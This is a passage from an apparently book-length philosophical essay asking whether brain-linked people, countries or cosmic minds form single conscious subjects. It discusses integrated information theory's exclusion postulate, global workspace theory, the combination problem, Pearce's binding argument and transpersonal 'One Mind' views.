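| Voluntary control | Each has less say over what they share | Senders choose each answer | Krista reacts to Tatiana's food |
| Integration and interdependence | Each relies on the other's mental processes | The Receiver needs the Senders for one game | Some control of each other's limbs |
| Mutual awareness and self-identification | They see themselves as one merged mind | They know they are cooperating | They talk to each other, as two people would |
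| Rapidity | The change is fast enough to disrupt identity | No merger | Joined before birth |

Zohny and Savulescu also name three points between two separate minds and one merged mind. "Connected companions" are an ordinary couple who call and text. A "harmonized pair" use a brain link to share some thoughts and feelings but remain two people. A "singular duo" have merged completely and share a single psychology.

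The factors don't have to increase together. A couple could share vivid sensations for years and still disagree about everything, and two colleagues could pool their knowledge without sharing feelings. Zohny and Savulescu also don't say how much each factor should count, so their list can be used to describe a partial merger but not to rank two different ones.

Voluntary control is the most awkward factor for engineers. A responsible designer would let Ruth decide which thoughts reach Idris and let her disconnect whenever she liked. But every safeguard that lets Ruth withhold a thought also keeps her and Idris further from being one mind.

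## Whether a merged system would be a single subject

Suppose Ruth and Idris, the imaginary radiologists, give up every safeguard and accept a link as rich as the one between the two halves of a brain. They would then decide everything together and could hide nothing from each other. It would still be unclear who, if anyone, has the experiences. When parts that are conscious, or were conscious before, join into a whole, the result might be one experience, many, or both.

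To ask this without assuming an answer, we need a neutral definition of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, treat a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together. Their Marcel sips warm tea, tastes the cake crumbs in it and remembers his days in Combray. There is something it is like to have all three at once, so they belong to one subject. If Ruth sees a shadow while Idris hears a door slam, and nobody experiences the shadow together with the slam, there are two subjects. After a full merger, somebody would experience both. (The definition covers a single moment, so it doesn't tell us whether that somebody is Ruth.)

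That leaves four possible outcomes. Ruth and Idris might remain two subjects who learn about each other very quickly. One new subject might replace them or exist alongside them. Or there might be no definite whole number of subjects.

### Whether a country could be conscious

Nobody has joined two adult brains, but countries already contain millions of conscious people who exchange information all day. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that such a country probably has a stream of experience of its own, in addition to those of its citizens. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of the way their matter is organised, with no need for a soul. The argument has five premises:

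1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious, even with very different bodies.
3. Some of these aliens could be scattered in space or consist of smaller creatures, so a group can be conscious.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, a group doesn't have to be very clever to qualify.
5. The United States has the kinds of properties that materialists think make rabbits and aliens conscious.

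The third premise relies on two invented species. Sirian supersquids keep most of their brains in a thousand detachable tentacles, which communicate by light, so a supersquid can still think as one animal when its limbs are spread across the sea. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but instead of neurons they have ten million insects, none of which understands Shakespeare. If such visitors made friends and argued about philosophy, it would seem like prejudice to deny that they were conscious because of how their brains were built.

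For the fifth premise, Schwitzgebel compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells in an eye, and most of what they see is the work of other people. If only one part in 300 of this stimulation counts as exchange between people, the total is

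(3 × 10^8 × 10^8) / 300 = 10^14.

The match depends partly on choosing 300, and people ignore most of what reaches their eyes. Schwitzgebel replies that neurons also filter out much of what they receive. He puts more weight on how the country is organised. It pursues goals, watches for asteroids that might threaten it, counts itself in a census and tells other countries what it thinks of them. He doubts a hamster coordinates its behaviour any better.

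This premise is the easiest to resist, because materialists disagree about which kind of organisation matters. One objection, which David Chalmers suggested but did not endorse, is that a country may owe its abilities mostly to clever citizens and only slightly to the relations among them. A mammoth steered by two little people talking to each other in its hump might behave intelligently, but it is hard to believe that it would feel anything of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people with a massive flow of information between them are very different from two people chatting. He also points out that much of a rabbit's thinking happens inside subsystems, such as the one that spots a snake, which then pass on their results.

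His answer may help the United States, but it doesn't help Ruth and Idris, who are much more like the two people in the hump. Their best hope of being a single subject is a link that carries half-formed impressions, because then the diagnosis would come from the relation between them and not just from two experts comparing conclusions.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes another way to deny that a country is conscious. Roughly, a group is not conscious in its own right if it works only because its members have thoughts about the group. Soldiers fight for a country they know about, but an anthead's insects know nothing of the anthead. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that the principle seems designed to get the desired answer and may not exclude all real groups. The principle also makes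 a group's experience depend on details inside its members. If the insects learned what they were part of, the anthead would apparently stop feeling anything, even though it might still be able to quote Shakespeare.

Schwitzgebel does not insist on his conclusion and suggests that he may instead have given materialists a challenge, or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

Like Danaher and Petersen, the philosopher Christian List counts firms as agents, but he doubts that they are subjects. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) argues that a firm can also be aware of a fact, in the sense that the fact is available to guide what the firm does. List even describes his university as sleeping when it shuts down for the holidays and waking up if the press uncovers a scandal, though none of this requires the university to feel anything.

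List says we need a bridge principle to infer what a system feels from what it does. Such a principle specifies which functional properties go with experience. Whether a group or a merged pair is conscious then depends on which bridge principle is true.

### A shared workspace or shared biology

Global workspace theory offers one such principle. It divides the mind into many specialised processes that work mostly outside consciousness and a shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. Schwitzgebel's *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* gives the example of someone absorbed in a philosophy book while a car horn sounds faintly in the distance. The ears register the horn, but the reader is not conscious of it. If the horn catches the reader's attention, the brain broadcasts the sound, and the reader can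 think about it, mention it and remember it. According to the theory, this availability makes the sound conscious.

So the number of subjects depends on how many workspaces there are. If Idris's memory enters Ruth's brain as an input, like a sound, she may have a sudden impression of an old scan, but they still have separate workspaces. If everything either brain broadcasts is immediately available for memory, speech and planning in both, they have one workspace and presumably form one subject. Sotala and Valpola's proposal, in which each brain helps determine what the other attends to, would move them toward a single workspace.

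List notes that the theory allows groups to be conscious in principle, but the internet doesn't obviously qualify. It makes a vast amount of information available, but personalised feeds show different things to different people, which is nearly the opposite of a broadcast. News of a major earthquake briefly comes closer to a broadcast. If a worldwide workspace did exist, the theory would allow both it and its members to be conscious.

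List's main objection is that the theory explains how information becomes available but only asserts that available information is felt. The theory therefore leaves open whether a group that met every condition would feel anything.

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. On this view, a link that carried only sensations might leave Ruth and Idris as separate subjects, because each would still keep track of their own states. They would be more likely to become one subject if a single system monitored both brains. List can easily imagine a group that represents its own beliefs, but he thinks these theories are too demanding, since they may imply that most animals are not conscious.

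Biological theories tie consciousness to brains or living bodies. They count against a worldwide network of people and computers being a single subject, but allow that two merged living brains might be one. One version, which Andy Clark has discussed, requires different groups of neurons to act together with millisecond precision. Two people in one room might manage this with a good enough link, but it would be much harder for people on opposite sides of the world. Light takes about a tenth of a second to travel 20,000 kilometres through optical fibre, or about four cycles of the 40-per-second brain rhythm that some researchers have associated with consciousness.

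Synchrony can't be the whole explanation, though. As List points out, neurons fire intensely and in step during a generalised seizure, when the patient is unconscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness to the way a living body keeps itself alive. If he is right, joining Ruth's and Idris's cortices might not be enough to make them a single subject, because they would still have two hearts to regulate and two bodies to feed. Schwitzgebel would ask why this rules out consciousness in a country, which also feeds itself, repairs itself and defends its borders. He thinks defenders of biological theories need to explain what is special about neurons, and that the features they could cite tend to be ones a country has too.

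### Integrated information and the exclusion postulate

Integrated information theory gives the most precise answer about mergers, and the strangest. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004. It says that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a whole, a quantity called Φ (phi). List uses a simplified version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the theory:

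1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state becomes. This shows how much A depends on B.
3. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two numbers.
4. Repeat for every possible division and find the one where the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their size. The sum for that division is Φ.

Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we know only where the first switch is now, its next position is a coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. The same is true of the second, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch ignored the other and flipped itself, Φ would be zero. If two of the copying pairs sit side by side with no connection between them, each pair still has a Φ of 2 bits, but the four switches together have a Φ of zero, because we can separate the pairs without cutting any connection.

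The theory also needs a rule for systems that overlap. Ruth's brain has some Φ, and so does the larger system made up of her brain and Idris's. Under the exclusion postulate, when systems overlap, only the one with the most Φ is conscious.

Φ is far too hard to calculate for real brains, so the numbers below are invented. We assume that Ruth's and Idris's brains each have a Φ of 10, and that adding links between them changes only their joint Φ.

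| Links between the brains | Ruth's brain | Idris's brain | Both together | Who is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 10 | 10 | 2 | Ruth and Idris |
| Many | 10 | 10 | 6 | Ruth and Idris |
| Very many | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | Ruth and Idris |
| Slightly more | 10 | 10 | 10.1 | One joint subject |
| More still | 10 | 10 | 11 | One joint subject |

For most of the process, the joint system isn't conscious. Ruth and Idris remain two subjects, even if they exchange a great deal of information and finish each other's thoughts. When the joint value passes 10, a single subject replaces them both. Removing a few links would bring back two subjects.

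The joint value only has to exceed 10, so if Φ measures the amount of consciousness, merging could cut the total from 20 to just over 10. If the two brains have different values, the joint value has to exceed the higher one. If Ruth's brain had 10, Idris's 7 and the joint system 9, the joint system would not be conscious, because it overlaps Ruth's brain, which has a higher value, and Idris would stay conscious.

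Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has worked on the theory with Tononi, accepts this consequence. In organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, he says that if a link between his brain and his interviewer's passed the threshold, a new "über-mind" would replace them both: "Hans? Gone. Christoph? Gone." Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025) reports that he later suggested using Neuralink to share a brain with the neurosurgeon he was debating.

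Critics find the crossing absurd because so little changes physically. A single extra connection might raise the value from 9.9 to 10.1. Ruth's neurons would fire almost exactly as before, and she may still say that she feels fine, but she would no longer be conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many ballot measures that the country integrates more information than any one voter's brain. By the exclusion postulate, a single mail-in ballot could then make every voter lose consciousness without anyone noticing.

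The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar problem for an older rule of the same kind. The rule implies that if tiny conscious creatures moved into someone's brain and each did the job of a neuron, that person would become unconscious, even though the person behaved as before. Under the exclusion postulate, the person would become unconscious only if the creatures had more Φ than the brain they formed.

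Tononi defends the postulate by arguing that experience always has definite borders and that, without some rule, every brain would contain many overlapping subjects: the whole brain, the brain minus one neuron, and so on. He also appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. Schwitzgebel replies that the razor is hard to apply to parts and wholes, since nobody thinks a hydrogen atom is superfluous because we already have its proton and electron. It is also odd to reject a group mind as too strange to believe while holding a theory on which a simple electronic component has a trace of consciousness.

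List expects Φ to be very low in existing groups, for three reasons. The departments of a company or state depend more on their own staff than on one another. A board of directors would keep working fairly well if some members behaved at random, because the other members and the rules would compensate. And most of the thinking takes place inside individual heads. He concludes that a corporation has less Φ than a mouse. A dense brain link would weaken all three reasons, and List allows that a group like those in science fiction could have a much higher Φ.

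The theory is even less favourable to a global brain made of ordinary computers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires physical integration, not merely functional integration. Software that lets email, maps and search work together does not count unless the chips affect one another in the right way. Tononi and Koch (2015) argue that systems with rich feedback loops tend to have high Φ, while those that pass signals in only one direction have little or none. On this theory, two uploaded minds running on conventional hardware might share every thought but have almost no consciousness to merge.

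### How the theories have fared in experiments

Good evidence links integration to consciousness. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute little to experience, and its circuits are much less interconnected. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is complex and widespread in people who are awake, but local or monotonous in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

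A large 2025 study by the Cogitate Consortium challenged two leading theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, by testing them against each other in experiments that supporters of both had agreed on in advance. The researchers showed people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay in sync for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this lasting synchrony. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, as the workspace updated. That burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain carried information about only some of what people saw.

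The experiments also confirmed some predictions of each theory, and neither side abandoned its theory. They tested where and when activity occurs in one brain, so they do not bear directly on the exclusion postulate. More than 100 researchers had already signed a letter in 2023 that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because its central claims are hard to test. Exclusion would be especially hard to test, because the joint subject might sincerely report that nobody had disappeared.

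### Minds that no one can count

Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that two subjects would suddenly become one. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which surgeons join two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. If the process really starts with two subjects and ends with one, either the number changes suddenly at some connection, or there is a stretch in which it is neither definitely two nor definitely one. They favour the second option because a sudden change would mean that a trivial physical difference determined how many conscious beings existed.

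Most theories of consciousness allow for cases between one subject and two. Idris's workspace might share 85% of its contents with Ruth's, or some information might reach speech and planning in both brains while other information reaches only her speech and his planning. It would be strange if there were an exact percentage at which two workspaces became one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that even abrupt changes in nature, such as freezing, have intermediate stages when we look closely.

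They describe two extreme cases. In the first, two alien brains share a little tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only one other, the faint sound of a distant motor. The aliens seem to be two subjects. In the second, the aliens share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot at the left edge of its vision and the other sees a red dot at the right edge. This looks more like one very slightly divided subject. If the first case gradually turns into the second, there is no obvious place to draw the line between two subjects and one.

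Counting subjects is even harder in a group with more members. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes an AI system in orbit that controls 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. There may be one subject with 200 bodies if the system and the robots are closely integrated, or 201 subjects if they only exchange messages. If the degree of integration is halfway between these, it would be misleading to say that there are 101 subjects, as if the machines were 101 ordinary people.

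Many people find partly unified experiences inconceivable, because whenever we try to imagine two experiences that are only partly together, we end up imagining them together or apart. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say this test is unfair because it requires a unified image of something that isn't unified. We can't imagine Ruth's shadow and Idris's door slam as a single experience without changing the case, yet two people can obviously have one experience each.

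This reply shows that our failure to imagine partial unity proves little, but not that partial unity is possible. Someone who feels certain that two experiences either belong together or don't can still accept that two subjects could suddenly become one, and integrated information theory at least offers a way to locate that change. The gradual view is uncomfortable for an engineer because, at some stages of a merger, the question of whether Ruth and Idris were still two subjects might have no answer, even for someone who knew every fact about their brains.

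### How small subjects could make a large one

Explaining how a merger could create a single subject at all is harder than saying when it does. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. Nobody thinks the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word. This is an early version of the combination problem, the question of how several small subjects could add up to a large one.

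Philosophers mostly discuss the problem in connection with panpsychism, the view that even the basic parts of matter have some simple experience. Panpsychists have to explain how the tiny experiences in a brain add up to a person's. *What it Might Be like to Be a Group Agent* argues that anyone who believes in group consciousness faces a similar problem. James's twelve men don't talk to one another, as linked people would. But if each man whispered his word to the rest, all twelve would know the sentence and there would still be no thirteenth thinker.

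Some materialists deny that there is any mystery. In the comments under *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind*, the blog's author says that the problem arises only for people who think consciousness can't be reduced to anything else. If consciousness is just a matter of having the right organisation, a group of people organised in the right way would be conscious. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain what would happen to Ruth and Idris as the group became conscious.

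Integrated information theory gives a rule for when a larger subject appears. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, thinks the theory could help panpsychists explain how smaller subjects combine if the two views were compatible, which in their present form they aren't. But under the theory's exclusion postulate, the larger subject replaces the smaller ones more than it combines them.

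In *Combining Minds* (2019), Roelofs argues that the small subjects can survive inside the large one because subjects can overlap. A single experience can belong to two subjects, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. When Ruth sees the shadow, the experience is hers and also part of what the larger subject sees, so nothing has to disappear or be copied. On this view, the answer to the opening question is that Ruth, Idris and the pair are all conscious.

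Roelofs goes further and holds that any collection of things is a conscious subject in this minimal sense. On this view, the pair was already a subject before surgery, though its experiences were almost entirely unrelated. The link gives those experiences enough structure for the pair to think. No new subject suddenly appears, but the existing one gradually comes to have something that deserves to be called a mind.

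This solution implies that there are many nearly identical subjects, which Tononi's exclusion postulate was meant to prevent. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* treats this result as absurd and as a reason to reject any theory that leads to it. Roelofs has a partial defence, since overlapping subjects share their experiences. If Ruth has a headache, many subjects share that one headache, so the amount of suffering does not grow with the number of subjects.

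A deeper objection is that experiences may not be separable in this way. The shadow might look different to a subject who also remembers last year's scan than to one who doesn't. If the rest of someone's mind affects how a thing looks, the pair's experience of the shadow can't be exactly the one Ruth has. The Hogan twins may illustrate this, since one reportedly dislikes foods that the other is happy to eat. They can share a single taste only if the liking is something separate that each of them adds, because if it were part of the taste, they would have two tastes.

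### Pearce's argument from binding

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that connecting brains and machines with wires could never make them a single subject. His argument in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) starts from the fact that experience is unified. Different parts of the brain process the colour, shape and movement of a ball, yet a person sees one moving red ball in one scene. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this binding.

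Pearce then argues that more than a billion separate Chinese people could never form a single subject, however they were connected. But neurons, as most scientists describe them, are also separate units that send each other signals. If signals can't unite people, he asks, why would they unite neurons? Since we do have unified experiences, he concludes that something else must unite the brain. He suggests quantum coherence, a physical condition in which the parts of a system have a joint state that can't be described as a separate state for each part.

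Digital computers work by keeping each bit distinct from the others, so in Pearce's view they can process information about the ball without anyone seeing it. He calls them zombies. If he is right, minds running on digital computers could not merge in the full sense because there would be no experience to unite, and only biological minds would be candidates. AI could still be very useful when attached to a conscious brain, and Pearce expects people to use it that way.

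Pearce admits this is not a mainstream view. The best-known objection comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who estimated that any large-scale coherence in a warm, noisy brain would collapse within about 10^−13 seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Pearce answers that experience could consist of a very rapid series of such states. He would still have to explain how states that vanish so quickly could influence what the neurons do, including what they make a person say about the unity of experience.

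Pearce's starting point is also open to dispute. Schwitzgebel would say that connected people might form a single subject, and he could reverse the comparison by arguing that since signals between neurons evidently produce one, signals between people might too. Pearce relies on a strong and widely shared intuition, but he doesn't support it with further argument.

Pearce also says that intelligent action is impossible without an almost real-time simulation of the world, which he attributes to binding. Driverless taxis, which run on digital chips, now build a model of the street from cameras and other sensors and use it to avoid cyclists. Either the taxis bind this information or they work without binding. Pearce could say that they have only a functional substitute for binding, with no experience behind it, but then that sort of intelligence doesn't require binding.

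Even if Pearce is right about digital computers, his argument doesn't rule out a nonliving machine that maintained the right quantum states. Using living brains wouldn't guarantee success either. If more than a billion people can't become one subject through any connections at all, then presumably two can't either, and electrodes would leave Ruth and Idris as separate as a telephone does. They would need whatever physical unity Pearce attributes to a single brain, and nobody knows how to extend that from one brain to two. Uploading them first would be worse, because it would end both their experiences before anyone could merge them.

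## The One Mind in transpersonal writing, and how it differs from a built global mind

Some writers in transpersonal psychology believe that minds are never separate, in which case engineers would not need to join those of Ruth and Idris, the imaginary radiologists. The field took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, when psychologists and psychiatrists such as Abraham Maslow and Stanislav Grof began to study mystical, meditative and drug-induced experiences. Its members disagree about whether these experiences reveal something about the world or only about the people who have them.

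### Dossey's thesis

The physician Larry Dossey thinks they reveal something about the world. His article *One Mind and why it matters* restates the premise of his *One Mind* (2013), that "we all are literally of One Mind". The One Mind includes every individual mind, past, present and future, with all its thoughts and feelings. Dossey places consciousness itself, which he considers fundamental, beyond the One Mind. He compares consciousness to the light in a film projector, which makes every image on the screen possible.

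Dossey also claims that the brain restricts and distorts consciousness rather than producing it, and that the feeling of being a separate self is one of the distortions. In his account, the One Mind is immortal because it has no boundaries in space or time, and it is also a pool of information that inventors and artists can draw on. He cites premonitions, near-death experiences and laboratory studies as evidence for these claims, and he rewrites the Golden Rule to match: "Be kind to others because in some sense they are you."

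Minds could be connected, or share information, without being one mind. Dossey writes in *Do We All Share One Mind?* that all minds "in some sense" connect, but a connection requires at least two minds. If Ruth could read Idris's thoughts from another city, there would still be two minds. Sharing a pool of information wouldn't make them one either, just as sharing a library doesn't turn its readers into one person. Only the claim that their separateness is an illusion amounts to a One Mind.

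### Schrödinger, Huxley and Jung

Of the many predecessors Dossey names, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger is among the closest to him. Havel's *Remarks on Schrödinger's Concept of Consciousness* traces Schrödinger's view from an essay of 1925 to one of 1960. Schrödinger held throughout that there is only one consciousness and that the appearance of many minds is an illusion, an idea he connected with Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Dossey mentions that Schrödinger's equations lie at the heart of quantum physics, but they can't have been his reason for this view, because he wrote the first essay shortly before he discovered them.

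The Marginalian (2022) quotes his best-known argument, that consciousness is "never experienced in the plural, only in the singular". He said that nobody had ever experienced more than one consciousness, and he saw no sign of it happening anywhere.

That may well be true, but we should also expect it if there are eight billion separate minds, each aware only of itself, so it doesn't show that there is only one mind.

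Schrödinger had a better argument for a single mind. If people directly know only their own perceptions, there should be as many worlds as there are people, yet we all seem to live in the same one. He thought this was because our minds are really one. Most people would say instead that a single world exists outside all of us and affects each of us in similar ways. Havel points out that this world may be no less strange than a single mind, because everyone knows it only through a private version. He is right that nobody can check what the world is like without relying on their own perceptions. But the ordinary view also explains why perceptions differ. Ruth sees the left side of a lamp and Idris the right because they are standing in different places. Someone who believes in a single mind needs another explanation for why that mind has two different views of the lamp.

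Havel suggests treating the one consciousness and the many individual ones as two levels of a single system, like a song and its performances. This is easier to believe, but it treats the many minds as real, whereas Schrödinger called them an illusion. The analogy is also limited because a song isn't conscious, as the one mind is supposed to be.

Dossey's idea that the brain restricts consciousness has a famous precedent in *The Doors of Perception*, the novelist Aldous Huxley's account of taking mescaline in 1953. Borrowing from the philosophers C. D. Broad and Henri Bergson, Huxley compared the brain to a reducing valve. It restricts what he called Mind at Large, which could in principle be aware of everything that happens anywhere. In his view, an animal that noticed everything would not survive for long, so the brain lets through only the small amount of awareness that is useful. Huxley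 thought mescaline opened the valve a little.

Even if the brain is a valve that narrows a larger mind, it doesn't follow that everyone shares the same larger mind. Ruth and Idris could each have a vast mind of their own, narrowed by their own brain. Huxley has to add the claim that there is only one Mind at Large.

The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung made a different claim. His collective unconscious is an inherited layer of the mind, with tendencies to form certain images, such as the wise old man or the trickster. Each person has their own set of these tendencies, much as each person has their own liver. In the terms Chalmers used for his imaginary twin, Ruth's collective unconscious and Idris's are qualitatively alike but not numerically identical. Jung sometimes wrote as if there were a deeper unity, especially late in life, but inherited images don't require one. Dossey treats the idea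 inconsistently. In one article he says that "collective unconscious" was Jung's name for the One Mind, and in the other he lists the collective unconscious among the fragments into which twentieth-century psychologists divided the mind.

Grof gave patients LSD in Prague and later in the United States. Some said they had become other people, animals or the whole universe, and he came to believe that the brain transmits consciousness more than it creates it. The American writer Ken Wilber also believes that mystics discover a real unity, but he is more careful about which experiences count as one. He warns against what he calls the pre/trans fallacy, which is confusing a state from before the self develops with one that goes beyond the self. A newborn who can't tell itself from its mother, for example, is in the earlier state and isn't enlightened. If a brain link left Ruth unsure whose thoughts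 she was having, Wilber might well say she had moved closer to the newborn's state.

Wilber also denies that a society is a larger version of an organism. When a dog crosses a room, all its cells go with it, but no society moves all its members like that. So someone can believe in a spiritual unity without believing that people are the cells of a global brain.

### Stricter versions in philosophy

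Cosmopsychism is the view that the universe as a whole is conscious and that everything in it, including each person's mind, depends on that consciousness. In *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, Miller (2017) distinguishes this view from the claim that only one thing exists. A cosmopsychist can hold that people are real but less basic than the whole, as a bump in a carpet is less basic than the carpet.

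The attraction is that cosmopsychists don't have to build a mind out of smaller ones, which is the combination problem that troubles panpsychists. Kastrup (2018), in *The Universe in Consciousness*, reaches a version of the view in four steps:

1. Physics describes matter by properties such as mass, charge and spin, and nothing about these explains why anything feels like something. Consciousness must therefore be basic.
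2. Conscious particles wouldn't help, because separate points of view can't combine into a new one.
3. Nothing forces us to believe in conscious particles anyway. Physicists divide what we perceive into particles, but the perceiver may have no such parts. A person on a television screen seems to consist of pixels, but the pixels belong to the screen.
4. There is good reason to treat the universe as a single whole, because quantum systems that interact become entangled and share a single joint state.

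Kastrup concludes that only cosmic consciousness exists. In his view, the physical world is how its thoughts look from outside, and experiences are something it does, as a dance is something a dancer does.

Materialists will reject the first step, and the fourth is weaker than it looks even for people who accept the others. Kastrup follows the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that a conscious observer breaks the chain of entanglement, so he leaves conscious living beings out of this part of the argument. Entanglement therefore supports the unity of stars and stones, but he needs another reason to include people like Ruth and Idris in the whole.

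The philosophers Daniel Kolak and Arnold Zuboff defend a more radical view that does not rely on a cosmic mind. They argue that there is only one subject, who has every experience in every body. Kolak calls this open individualism and Zuboff calls it universalism. On this view, Ruth still cannot feel what Idris feels. She no longer feels the toothache she had last Tuesday, yet she thinks she is the same person who had it. Kolak and Zuboff think that one subject can similarly be spread across bodies without any life having access to the others.

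In one argument, Zuboff imagines two unconscious people whose bodies exchange parts, one small piece at a time, until each is made entirely of the other's original matter. He says no single piece turns one person into the other, and he takes this as a sign that there was never a boundary between two subjects, though someone could equally conclude that the boundary is vague.

Zuboff (1990), in *One self*, adds a statistical argument. If you could exist only if nature produced one exact pattern, such as a particular set of genes or memories, your existence would be an enormous coincidence, because almost none of the possible patterns ever occur. If you are instead the subject of every experience, your existence is no coincidence, because any conscious creature would have been you.

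In one thought experiment, a million guests are asleep in a hotel, and the staff toss a coin to decide whether to wake all of them or only one, chosen at random. A guest who wakes up should think it a million times more likely that the staff woke everyone than that they woke only one. Zuboff thinks anyone who finds themselves alive should reason the same way.

But the guests were in the hotel before the coin landed, and each could have gone on sleeping. It isn't clear that people were waiting to exist before they were born. If they weren't, nobody had a tiny chance of being picked, and someone who exists has no luck to explain. The argument also counts mainly against tying a subject to an exact pattern, and there are other ways to avoid that. Kolak himself describes a rival view on which no lasting subject exists. The philosopher Garrett Thomson has proposed another, that the subject of experience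 isn't something that can be counted. If so, it is as wrong to say there is one subject as to say there are eight billion.

### How one subject could contain many

Dossey counts William James as a believer in a unitary mind, but in 1890 James wrote that the breach from one mind to another is "perhaps the greatest breach in nature". Near the end of his life he did come to believe in a wider consciousness, though he said he had to give up ordinary logic to do so. If James was right in 1890, it is hard to see how one subject could contain many who don't share one another's experiences, which philosophers call the decombination problem.

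Miller turns the problem into an argument. Like Schwitzgebel and Nelson, he starts from experiences that someone has together, which he calls unified. He calls a set of experiences bounded when they are unified with one another and with nothing outside the set. He assumes that every subject's experiences must be both. Applied to Ruth's shadow and Idris's door slam, the argument runs:

1. The cosmos is a subject, and Ruth and Idris are subjects within it.
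2. The cosmos has all their experiences as a unified whole, so the shadow and the slam are unified.
3. Ruth's experiences are bounded and do not include the slam, so the shadow and the slam are not unified.
4. Statements 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the cosmos, Ruth and Idris can't all be subjects.

Miller's own solution is to ask for whom the experiences are unified. The contradiction disappears because the shadow and the slam are unified for the cosmos but not for Ruth, who never experiences the slam. This solution fits Roelofs's view that subjects can overlap, and it faces the same difficulty, because the shadow may look different to a subject who also experiences everything else.

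It doesn't explain why there is a Ruth at all. Fifty experiences can form more than a quadrillion sets. One contains the shadow and everything else Ruth is experiencing, while another contains the shadow, a fisherman's cold feet and a child's boredom in Lima. Cosmopsychists need to explain why the first set belongs to a separate subject and the second doesn't. Roelofs accepts that both do, but few people who believe in a One Mind would want that many minds inside it.

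Miller also considers a cosmic subject whose experiences are never unified. He rejects the idea because nobody can imagine being such a subject. This is not a strong reason, because Schwitzgebel and Nelson's warning about imagination applies here too. But "One Mind" is hardly the right name for a mind that never has two people's experiences together.

A third reply is to deny that the cosmic consciousness is a subject. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* presents the philosopher Miri Albahari's view as a natural successor to cosmopsychism for this reason. If the cosmic experiences belong to nobody, there is no larger subject that has to contain Ruth and Idris. This reply creates a serious problem for Dossey, though, because such a consciousness would not be someone who knows what every person knows.

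Itay Shani compares a person to a vortex in an ocean of consciousness, where experience becomes so concentrated that it loses touch with the rest. Kastrup objects that concentration doesn't cut anything off. A reader who focuses on one word can still see the rest of the page. In *Beyond Combination*, Shani and Joachim Keppler propose a physical basis for the view. They identify cosmic consciousness with the vacuum state of quantum field theory, the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space, and argue that ordinary consciousness emerges from it. Even if they have found a physical process that makes each brain distinctive, they still have to show that it makes experience private.

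### Kastrup's reply from dissociation

Kastrup bases his own reply on psychiatry. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have several centres of awareness, which psychiatrists call alters. He proposes that something similar happens in the cosmic mind and that each living being is one of its alters.

He pictures a mind as dots joined by arrows. Each dot is an experience, and each arrow is an association that lets one experience call up another, as a smell calls up a memory. A healthy mind has a path from any dot to any other, but in a dissociated mind some arrows disappear and a cluster of dots loses its connection to the rest. Ruth would be one such cluster, which is why she can't reach Idris's thoughts by shifting her attention.

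To show how powerful dissociation can be, Kastrup describes a German woman whose case doctors reported in 2015. Some of her alters said they were blind, while others could see. When a blind alter was in control, the usual electrical signs of vision were missing from her brain activity even though her eyes were open. The signs returned when a sighted alter took control.

The case is striking, but people can deliberately weaken such signals by unfocusing their eyes. The woman's alters also took turns, whereas Ruth and Idris are conscious at the same time. Kastrup cites older reports of alters that stayed active while another was in charge, including one of a patient known as Miss Beauchamp. These reports depend heavily on what patients told their therapists, and psychologists still argue about how far suggestion creates or shapes alters.

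The blogger Peter Hankins raised another difficulty in *Alters of the Cosmos* (Conscious Entities, 2018). If the same process produces both people and patients' alters, why doesn't each alter get a new body? Kastrup quotes this question in *Looking back, looking forward, and the "tyrant in me"* (2018), and elsewhere he has pointed to patients whose alters appear as separate characters in the same dream. The comparison is ingenious because a dream is a world inside one mind. But Hankins also asks why the alters of a cosmic mind should look like evolved animals, and the dreams don't explain that.

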